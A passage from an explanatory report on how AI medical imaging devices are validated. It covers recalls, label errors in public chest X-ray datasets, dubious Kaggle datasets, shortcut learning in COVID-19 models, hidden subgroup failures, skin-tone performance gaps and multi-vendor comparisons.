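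The bulk reviews are therefore good evidence of what doctors and hospitals can learn about a device before buying it, but much weaker evidence of how companies tested it. A hospital that wants to know the sample size or the reference standard can ask the manufacturer, and a refusal would be informative.

### Recalls and missing validation

Two studies suggest that devices with no validation in their summaries have more problems after launch, as might be expected if missing validation often reflected weak testing. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found recalls for 60 (6.3%). After adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported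 clinical validation as for the rest (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

Windecker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 903 devices they reviewed. Companies had recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study (2.6%) and 30 of the 398 without one (7.5%).

A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, rather than a removal from the market, and one device can have many recalls. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for their 60 devices and attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors, which a better test set might catch. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. These early recalls are consistent with flaws that more testing before launch could have found.

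But many recalls had nothing to do with an algorithm's accuracy. The review of 691 devices lists recalls for a faulty lock that stopped a scanner from working, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and short battery life, which testing on labeled images would not have revealed. It also describes one recall for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis.

Hardware could also explain part of the link between recalls and missing validation. In Windecker and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12% of products that combined software with a physical device (29 of 239), but 2% of software-only products (14 of 664). If makers of scanners with built-in AI also report clinical studies less often, validation would appear to prevent recalls even if it had no effect. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, though their adjustment for manufacturer type may have accounted for some of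 the difference, since publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls.

The association between recalls and what companies reported about their testing is worth taking seriously, especially since two teams found it. But neither study can show that a larger or better test would have prevented the recalls.

### Tracking devices after launch

Recalls are also a poor measure of how often a program gives wrong answers, because someone first has to notice a problem. The review of 691 devices found 489 reports of adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), involving 36 of the devices. A scanner that won't start is easy to report, but if a program fails to flag a small nodule and the radiologist misses it too, the error may go unnoticed until the patient develops symptoms, and perhaps nobody will connect it to the software.

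In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure how well AI devices perform in actual use. It wrote that static benchmarks don't predict how a device will behave as settings change. A benchmark's patients and equipment stay the same, while a hospital may buy a new scanner or start screening younger patients. This limitation applies to a company's private test set as much as to a public one, since both describe past cases.

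In November 2026 ECRI, which distributes the AHA's ECG recordings, set out a plan to work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals. To calculate error rates from error reports, hospitals would need to record how many patients each device was used on and which software version it ran. Measuring sensitivity would be harder, because hospitals would also have to find out which unflagged patients had the disease.

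## What audits of public datasets found about labels, duplicates and documentation

Anyone can download an open dataset and examine its cases, which outsiders can't do with the private test sets used for most authorized devices. Radiologists who examined the best-known chest X-ray datasets disagreed with a large share of the labels.

### Rereading the X-rays

NIH's software took the labels in ChestX-ray14 from radiologists' reports. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, went back to the images. A radiologist himself, he reviewed 50 images for each label under two rules. The lenient rule accepted a label if the finding could plausibly be there, and the strict rule was closer to everyday practice. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists do a similar check on MIMIC-CXR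 and CheXpert, with 20 images per label from each collection. The table gives the percentage of labels that the radiologists accepted:

| Label | ChestX-ray14 (lenient / strict rule) | MIMIC-CXR (first / second radiologist) | CheXpert (first / second radiologist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 76 / 62 | 85 / 80 | 85 / 75 |
| Enlarged heart | 70 / 52 | 80 / 95 | 50 / 65 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 74 / 70 | 55 / 70 | 70 / 65 |
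| Pneumonia | 60 / 50 | 45 / 40 | 35 / 15 |
| Pneumothorax | 90 / 90 | 30 / 40 | 20 / 40 |

The two radiologists accepted between 49% and 59% of all the labels they checked in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. These percentages can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole collections, because the sample had as many images of rare findings as of common ones. The samples were also small. If a radiologist accepts 8 labels out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 22% to 61%. The two radiologists disagreed on about one image in five.

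In MIMIC-CXR, they agreed least with the lung cancer labels, accepting 15% and 30% of them. But the labeling scheme that both collections use has no lung cancer category, only "lung lesion", which can be benign, so some of those errors may come from renaming the category.

The pneumothorax figures differ so much partly because the reviewers seem to have used different rules. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in ChestX-ray14 showed a chest drain, a tube inserted to let the air out, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. Oakden-Rayner appears to have accepted these, since a patient with a drain technically has a pneumothorax. Among images without a drain, he accepted only 60% of the labels, though that figure probably rests on about ten images. For the pneumothorax company, the drains are a bigger problem than the average error rate, because its program is supposed to find untreated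 cases but could score well on this dataset by detecting drains.

Emphysema, a lung disease, had the least accurate labels in ChestX-ray14, with 14% correct even under the lenient rule. Most of the images with this label instead showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The software had matched the word "emphysema" without distinguishing the two conditions.

Radiologists' own labels can also mislead if the instructions are vague. For MURA, a Stanford collection of arm and hand X-rays, radiologists marked each exam as normal or abnormal while writing their reports. Oakden-Rayner reread 714 exams and found that the radiologists had marked 92% of those with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team told him privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age.

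### Why reports and images disagree

Some wrong labels are software errors. Rafferty and Rajan compared the disputed labels with the original reports. The report agreed with the radiologists rather than the label for 64 of 70 disputed images in CheXpert and 61 of 71 in MIMIC-CXR, although the three categories given for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74, so at least one figure is slightly off. In one case, the software labeled an image as pneumonia although its report ended with "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

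Better software would prevent such mistakes, but a report doesn't list everything the image shows. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared radiologists' labels for CheXpert's test images with labels from a radiologist who saw only the summary section of each report. The radiologists who read the images found an enlarged heart in 151 of the 500 exams, and the report label was negative in 101 of these.

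A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements between report readers and image readers found several causes. In intensive care, where patients get repeated X-rays, the reporting radiologist may not mention an enlarged heart that hasn't changed. Sometimes the finding is in the body of the report but not in the summary. Reporting radiologists also know the patient's history and have seen earlier images, so they may write that fluid in the lungs has "decreased", which counts as a positive label, when someone looking only at the new image would see no fluid. The study also instructed report readers to mark only the most specific condition and image readers to mark every condition present, which caused some of the disagreement.

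Oakden-Rayner mainly blamed incomplete reports for the errors in ChestX-ray14. Findings left out of reports can explain why about a quarter of the "no finding" images did show something, but not why he saw no enlarged heart in 30% of the images labeled with one. Software errors and the reporting radiologist's extra knowledge explain those errors better. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) supports this with 194 chest X-ray exams, out of 1,000, that had an abnormal report even though reviewers found nothing abnormal in the image.

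*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), from Cambridge, England, provides the most direct comparison of image labels with report labels. Two radiologists labeled 650 images and, separately, the matching reports. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of 794 findings in the images, 469 (59%) had a negative label in the report. Of 618 findings in the reports, 245 (40%) had a negative label in the image.

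The two radiologists agreed closely when they read reports but much less when they read images. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, their agreement on the images was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Labels from reports are therefore easier to reproduce, but they don't necessarily describe the image more accurately.

Fytas and colleagues then ranked a range of models using each set of labels. For fluid around the lungs, the two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.96. For atelectasis, they were almost unrelated (0.21) among one group of models, which combine images with text and had been tuned by the team on local X-rays. The same program could therefore rank best under one set of labels and be mediocre under the other. Neither set is right for every purpose, since the report draws on information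 that the image readers lacked. But a company that claims its program finds something in an image needs labels that describe the image.

The Radiological Society of North America combined the two sources in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026). A language model proposed labels for 13,735 unreleased chest X-ray exams based on their reports, and radiologists checked the labels for 1,000 of those exams. This takes far less work than rereading every exam. But the team selected only exams that the model had labeled with at least one finding, so it could not select an exam whose only finding was missing from the report. Radiologists who see a proposed label may also lean toward accepting it.

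### What a perfect program scores when labels are wrong

Suppose that 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, at random, and that a program is right about every patient. On 1,000 X-rays, it would appear to perform like this:

| | Half the cases diseased | 10% of cases diseased | 1% of cases diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases labeled diseased | 450 | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy cases labeled diseased | 50 | 90 | 99 |
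| Apparent sensitivity | 450 of 500, or 90% | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or about 8% |
| Apparent specificity | 450 of 500, or 90% | 810 of 820, or about 99% | 891 of 892, or 99.9% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle column, 100 patients have the disease and the program flags exactly those 100. But the test set has 180 patients labeled as diseased, 90 of whom are healthy. The program correctly leaves those 90 unflagged, but each one counts as a miss. The program's AUC would fall from 1 to about 0.90, 0.74 and 0.54 in the three columns.

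In general, if *e* is the share of wrong labels, a perfect program's apparent sensitivity is:

(1 − *e*) × prevalence ÷ ((1 − *e*) × prevalence + *e* × (1 − prevalence))

Random errors also bring programs' scores closer together. When half the cases are diseased, a program with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% would appear to score 86% on both, so its five-point gap from the perfect program would shrink to four. The better program would still score higher on average, but a company would need more cases to show the difference.

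Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage because a program may learn them. If the wrong labels tend to occur with something visible, such as a chest drain, a program trained on similar labels can reproduce some of the mistakes. A program that reproduced all of them would score 100%, higher than the perfect program, despite being wrong about 100 patients. Oakden-Rayner warns that testing doesn't reveal such failures when the test cases come from the same flawed dataset as the training cases. He recommends that dataset creators also release a smaller test set that experts have labeled by looking at the images.

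### Copies and mixtures

A dataset can have far fewer independent cases than images. In ChestX-ray14, 43% of the patients had more than one image, and they account for 84% of the images. Eighteen patients had more than 100. Oakden-Rayner suspects that many of these are daily X-rays from intensive care that barely change. Splitting the images at random will therefore put near-copies in both the training and test data, as happened when researchers split heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database.

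Duplicates are harder to notice across datasets with different names. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers badly needed chest images of infected patients, and many public repositories let anyone contribute. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) describes "Frankenstein datasets", assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. A developer could train on one dataset and test on another without knowing that they shared images. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) traced how these collections were connected and warned about overconfident benchmark results.

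A program that is right on 75% of new images and 98% of the images it trained on will appear to be about 84% accurate if 40% of the test images were also in its training data. The developer would report this figure as external validation, and nobody could find the error from the paper alone.

Unofficial copies on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where users share datasets, cause similar problems. Both sites explain which licenses are suitable, but they don't review what users enter, and Reinke and colleagues note that users often leave the documentation fields empty. If a copy lacks the original license, a company may not realize that the owner forbids commercial use. If it lacks patient identifiers, the company can't keep each patient's images together when it splits the data. The copy may also never receive corrections made to the original labels.

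### Photos and tables of unknown origin

Some popular datasets have no reliable original source to check against. In 2019 a retired engineer downloaded children's photos from websites about autism and uploaded them to Kaggle along with photos of other children. Half of the more than 2,900 photos were labeled autistic. Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses, and the families had probably not agreed to let researchers use the photos.

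In late 2025 the publisher Springer Nature began retracting papers that had trained neural networks on these photos. It planned to retract 38 publications and remove the text of all but one, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* later reported that the engineering society IEEE had issued expressions of concern about 25 articles, and that some papers from other publishers were still available without a retraction.

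Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for violating the site's terms, but people kept using it. Its creator then shared it through Google Drive, and two other Kaggle users posted what appeared to be copies. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter asked Google, which owns Kaggle, for comment.

In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found 125 studies that had built prediction models from two Kaggle tables of supposed patient records, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They checked the tables against nine items on data origin from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. Both tables scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where Gibson works. Nobody could say when, where, why or how the data were collected.

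Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that the stroke and diabetes tables contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real hospital records. Papers that used the stroke table gave conflicting accounts of its origin, including clinics in Bangladesh and records from the consultancy McKinsey. When critics questioned one paper, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted that paper, and QUT counted seven retractions by July 2026.

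Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that researchers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke calculators were still online. None of this shows that an FDA-authorized device relied on either table, since a patent doesn't require proof that a device works. A company following the FDA's 2025 draft guidance would also have to state which hospitals the data came from and when they were collected, which nobody can do for these tables.

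Kaggle told Retraction Watch that the tables didn't violate its terms. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" on the site, but said the datasets were not meant as primary evidence for medical research or decisions. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that Kaggle removed a set of supposed stroke photos, which included Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney, in response to a copyright complaint from a dental journal. Critics had pointed out months earlier that the photos lacked confirmed diagnoses.

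A small public table can also dominate a field without anyone suspecting fraud. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 AI studies on kidney disease, and 60 had used the same table of 400 cases or a direct copy. Another 10 used other public benchmarks. All 70 detected or classified existing disease rather than predicting future disease. A developer who wants to claim early prediction needs records that follow patients over time, however well a program does on the popular table.

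### What the documentation leaves out

Organized competitions document their data better than an anonymous Kaggle upload, but they still omit much of what a device maker needs. Reinke and colleagues searched websites, design documents and papers for the 458 tasks in their review of imaging competitions:

| Information | Tasks that lacked it |
|---|---|
| Scanner or other device used | 43% |
| Description of the patients | 41% |
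| How organizers selected the cases | 49% |
| Patients' sex | 70% |
| How much the people labeling the cases disagreed | 74% |

The FDA's draft guidance asks for most of this. Some organizers may be able to supply the missing details, so a company could write to them before rejecting a dataset. The details become harder to obtain as time passes and researchers change jobs.

About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States, while about 1% used data from Africa and about 1% from South America. This is a serious gap for hospitals in those regions. For an FDA submission, the large US share is an advantage, and the bigger weakness is that the typical task used data from only one center, while the FDA suggests at least three.

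Organizers had made 81% of the datasets publicly available, though many required registration (38% of tasks) or the organizers' approval (20%). Reinke and colleagues found problems with licensing or access in 80% of the tasks they could assess. That figure overstates how many are unusable, because it includes cases such as required registration under a restrictive license, which may be legal. The clearer failures are the 16% for which the reviewers found no license and the 8% that had a license but whose data could no longer be downloaded.

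*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) scored four well-known datasets on 22 criteria. BraTS, a collection of brain tumor scans, got 39%. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which has ten tasks on outlining organs and tumors, got 30%, LIDC-IDRI got 27%, and CheXpert got 20%.

These scores need caution because Muthu and Shalen are promoting their own standard, also called VIDS, and took the criteria from it. A dataset loses points for not using a particular file format or not having a file that identifies it as a dataset. CheXpert also loses points for lacking outlines of each abnormality, which aren't needed to test whether a disease is present. A dataset in the VIDS format gets 100% by design, and it can pass the automatic check on the origin of its labels with little more than an annotator's ID and the name of a software tool.

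The more useful score, for where the labels came from, averaged about 8%. The four datasets rarely included a record of who had labeled each case, when, with what tool, and whether anyone had checked the result. Some of this information is in the published papers, but a company investigating a suspicious label needs it for each case.

### Questions for a dataset's creators

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gives dataset creators a list of questions to answer in writing. Creators explain why they made the dataset, who paid for it, what each record represents, and whether there are known errors or duplicates. They also describe how they collected the data, whether people consented, and what nobody should use the dataset for. Finally, they state who will correct mistakes and whether older versions will stay available. Garbin and colleagues used this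 format to document CheXpert.

In December 2024, an international group published the STANDING Together recommendations, which focus on bias in health data. Under these, dataset creators should report which groups of patients are in the dataset, who is missing and why, and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. They should also say whether errors or missing values are more common in some groups. Users should check how well their program works for groups at risk of worse results. For the Kaggle stroke table, even the most basic of these details, which groups of patients it includes, is not reliably known.

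There is little direct evidence on how many dataset creators follow either set of recommendations. Reinke and colleagues found documentation gaps in competitions that ran from 2018 to 2023, so the idea of datasheets had not made thorough documentation routine. Those competitions were too early to show whether STANDING Together has helped. In 2025, RSNA started ATLAS, a searchable catalog of standard descriptions of datasets and models. Like datasheets, it relies on people to fill in the descriptions accurately.

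Reinke and colleagues suggest that conferences require clear licenses and machine-readable descriptions for the competitions they host. Conferences would also have to check compliance afterward, because only 40% of peer-reviewed competitions released their data under the license the conference had approved.

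## What happens when algorithms are tested at other hospitals

An audit can find wrong labels and duplicate images, but it can't show how a program will do on another hospital's patients. Researchers who tested programs on such patients often found lower scores, and in several cases they worked out why.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from NIH's research hospital, from Mount Sinai in New York, or from both. They tested each network on new patients from its own source and on patients from elsewhere, including a hospital network in Indiana. The study used 158,323 X-rays in all, and the AUCs were:

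| Trained on | New patients, same source | Patients from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The score fell in all five comparisons, but only three of the drops were statistically significant. The other two were in Indiana, where just 39 images had a pneumonia label. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there ran from 0.64 to 0.81, so the test could have missed a substantial loss.

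The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had by far the highest score when tested on X-rays from the same hospitals it was trained on, but it was no better at finding pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, about the same as the networks trained on one source. The combined score was higher because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of NIH's. In the combined test set, about nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other cases came from NIH. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861.

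A neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell the hospitals apart identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, partly from the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side. To test the effect of the difference in pneumonia rates, the team built training sets with the same overall rate but varied the rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own X-rays but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Pooling data from hospitals with such different rates made the program worse, although pooling is usually good advice.

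A program can also gain accuracy within a single hospital by recognizing which X-ray machine took an image. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so recognizing the machine could help a program predict the diagnosis.

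Some of the lost accuracy may come from differences in labeling rather than differences in patients. Mount Sinai's labeling software counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility, while NIH's software was stricter. Because both the labels and the patients change between hospitals, the AUCs can't show how much of the drop comes from each.

Accuracy can also fall when the hospital stays the same. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the set used to develop it, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set overlapped with the first in time but continued almost a year longer.

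### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease, such as a metal token that appears in a hospital's X-rays. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

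DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to see what they would learn. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, which others had gathered from journal figures and websites, with NIH's chest X-rays from before the pandemic. The models did well on new images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers expected models trained on the Spanish data to do better, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region, but those models also did much worse on outside images.

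Because a drop like this doesn't show what a model relied on, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted side markers, arrows or the edges of the image. The team also trained another kind of network to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like infected patients' X-rays, and vice versa. It changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

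These methods only suggest what a model may be using, so the researchers edited the images to test this. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. This is the most convincing part of the study because the swap left the lungs unchanged.

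The team also ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals, and the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that they audited hundreds of models, because chance during training can change what a model learns.

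CT models had similar trouble. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) found only one earlier study that had tested its model on an independent dataset, where the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 56%.

A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy by recognizing men. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the half of the performance that was lost at the other hospital. They showed that the models used the patient's position, which also differed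 between patients with and without COVID-19 in the Spanish data, but they didn't show how much of the remaining performance it explained.

### Failures hidden in an average

Suppose a program catches 95% of cases of the common form of a disease and 50% of cases of a rarer form. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, it finds 855 of the 900 common cases and 50 of the 100 rare ones. Its overall sensitivity is 90.5%, which looks fine even though it misses half of the rare cases.

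Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for such failures in real models. One model found hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. A radiologist then sorted the 643 fractures in the test data by location and severity. Sensitivity was 90% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91% for the 81 in one less common location. Those are still good results, but the model missed subtle fractures at five times the overall rate, and doctors are most likely to want help with subtle fractures.

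They found a more serious failure in a model trained on NIH's chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Most of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain, as the audit of the labels found, so the overall figure mainly reflected how well the model recognized people whom doctors had already treated. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so an ordinary test at a second hospital might not expose the problem. The pneumothorax company should therefore report its model's sensitivity for patients without drains separately.

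Radiologists can find hidden subgroups by labeling each test case in more detail or by looking for a pattern in the model's errors. Both methods take time and depend on someone thinking of the right subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried software that groups images with similar features inside the model. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the group with the most errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest, which would have given a radiologist a strong hint about the hidden subgroup. On the MURA bone X-rays, the groups barely differed in how often they contained the conditions the team was looking for.

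Researchers are still trying to solve this. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to find subgroups when patient information is missing, because clinically important failures don't always follow the categories developers have on record. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), grouping images by a model's internal features has a basic weakness, because the model learns during training to ignore differences that seem irrelevant, such as how a machine processed the image. Those differences may not show up in its features even when they cause errors.

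Reporting results by age, sex, race and equipment, as the FDA requests, will therefore reveal only some of these failures. To catch the rest, a company would also have to report results by the form and severity of the disease, which the draft guidance mentions, and someone would have to label each test case accordingly.

### Patients missing from the data

Collections of skin images consist mostly of light-skinned patients. To measure the effect, Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, searched Stanford's records for biopsied skin lesions of Black patients. They matched these, where possible, with lesions of light-skinned patients who had the same diagnosis, the same gender and a similar age. An early version of the resulting Diverse Dermatology Images dataset had 440 images. The team used it to test three algorithms that classify lesions as benign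 or malignant:

| Algorithm | AUC on its original test data | AUC on light skin | AUC on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three algorithms did worse on dark skin, and DeepDerm did no better than chance. But most of the lost accuracy also appears on light skin, so skin tone can't be the main reason for it. The dataset has many uncommon diseases, and without them the overall AUCs were between 0.62 and 0.71. It also contains only lesions that looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy, which makes the benign ones harder to recognize than ordinary moles.

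The sensitivities are more alarming for patients. DeepDerm caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, while ModelDerm caught 41% and 12%. HAM 10000 had the best AUC of the three, meaning it ranked the lesions most accurately, but it caught only 4% of cancers overall, compared with 68% on its original test data. The threshold its developers had originally chosen was far too high for the new images. A company that reports only an AUC from an outside hospital could miss this kind of failure.

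The final version of the dataset has 656 images. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) reports that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Doctors' opinions are therefore a weaker reference standard for these patients, which is a good reason to use biopsies.

Later studies support a skin-tone gap but suggest that the mix of diseases matters more. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled earlier results and found an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. They took a model trained on skin cancer images and tested how well its features could sort other skin problems, such as eczema and infections, into seven categories. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy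 in each category) fell from 0.62 on cancer images to 0.21 on the other conditions, where guessing would give about 0.14. On the Diverse Dermatology Images, the gap between skin tones was 0.14. Across four models it ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, and the results weren't always worst on the darkest skin.

The two effects aren't on the same scale, because one test had seven categories and the other had two. The skin-tone test also had only 55 to 77 images per group, so it could easily have missed a consistent difference. But a company that adds dark-skinned patients with melanoma to its data can't assume that its program will work on dark-skinned patients with eczema.

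Three of the four models were foundation models, which developers train on large, varied collections and then adapt to many tasks. Two were trained on skin images and one on ordinary photographs. All three lost less accuracy on the unfamiliar diseases than the cancer model did, with scores of 0.31 to 0.36. Even the model trained on ordinary photographs beat the cancer model on those diseases, which suggests that narrow training had made the cancer model somewhat less flexible.

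Foundation models still perform much worse for some patient groups than for others. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that MedGemma 1.5 scored 28% and LLaVA-Med scored 10% on the darkest skin type, the worst group for both. These figures come from the developers of a competing model, who had an interest in making the others look weak.

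Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often models labeled a sick patient as healthy. The models did this more often for under-served groups across three large chest X-ray datasets and one combined from several sources. This error matters most because it may delay a sick patient's care.

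A newer foundation model that combines images and text shows the same pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the model's underdiagnosis rates on the MIMIC X-rays differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, so part of the gap may come from using one threshold for everyone rather than from the model recognizing disease less well in some groups. Software extracted the labels for these X-rays from radiologists' reports, so the test would miss part of the problem if radiologists overlook disease more often in some groups.

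In *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect these models to work better across hospitals and scanners. They also cite an analysis in which improving overall accuracy may have made results worse for some patient groups. A company that builds on a foundation model still has to check how well its product works for each group.

### Products compared on the same patients

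Most of these experiments used research models. Buyers would learn more if a group independent of the vendors tested several commercial products on the same patients.

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues tested seven algorithms that detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The algorithms came from five companies, and one had FDA authorization. The researchers ran them on images from 23,724 US veterans screened in the Seattle and Atlanta areas. Sensitivity for disease that needed a specialist's attention ranged from 51% to 86%, so the least sensitive algorithm would miss about half of the patients with such disease.

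The algorithms had to analyze every image, including poor ones that some products would reject in normal use. This made the test harder than some companies' own studies, but the same requirement applied to all seven algorithms. The study showed that the choice of product matters, but hospitals can't tell from it which one to choose because the results weren't matched to company names.

In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial products on X-rays of 2,040 patients from Danish hospitals. Sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63% to 90%. All four products raised more false alarms on X-rays with several abnormalities than on simpler ones, so a product tested mostly on simpler X-rays could raise more false alarms than expected in a hospital full of very sick patients.

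Manufacturers have probably updated these products since, so the figures are not a guide to the versions sold today. The differences between products are the more lasting finding, since all four analyzed the same X-rays.

Such comparisons are rare partly because hospitals are reluctant to hand over patient data. *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) proposed sending the algorithms to the hospitals instead. Each hospital would prepare its cases by a common procedure, run the algorithms on its own computers without network access, and share only the scores. This would reduce the privacy risk, but someone at each hospital would still have to label the cases consistently.

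### What lower accuracy means for patients

None of these studies measured harm. The researchers ran algorithms on stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

Suppose 100 patients have an untreated pneumothorax. A radiologist working alone misses 20 of them, and a program misses 30. If their errors are unrelated and the radiologist acts on every correct flag, together they miss 6. If the program misses the same difficult cases as the radiologist, they still miss 20. If the radiologist starts looking less carefully at unflagged images, they could miss more than 20. The program's sensitivity is 70% in all three situations.

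The seriousness of the errors varies too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that their bone X-ray model did badly on worn joints but thought this would rarely matter to patients, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A program that does worse for some patients can still be better for them than their current care, since doctors may do worse for them too. The dermatologists tested on the Stanford images, for example, did worse on dark skin.

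To measure harm, researchers have to follow patients treated with and without the program. The review of registered trials found such trials for hardly any authorized devices.

### When accuracy held, and how developers restored it

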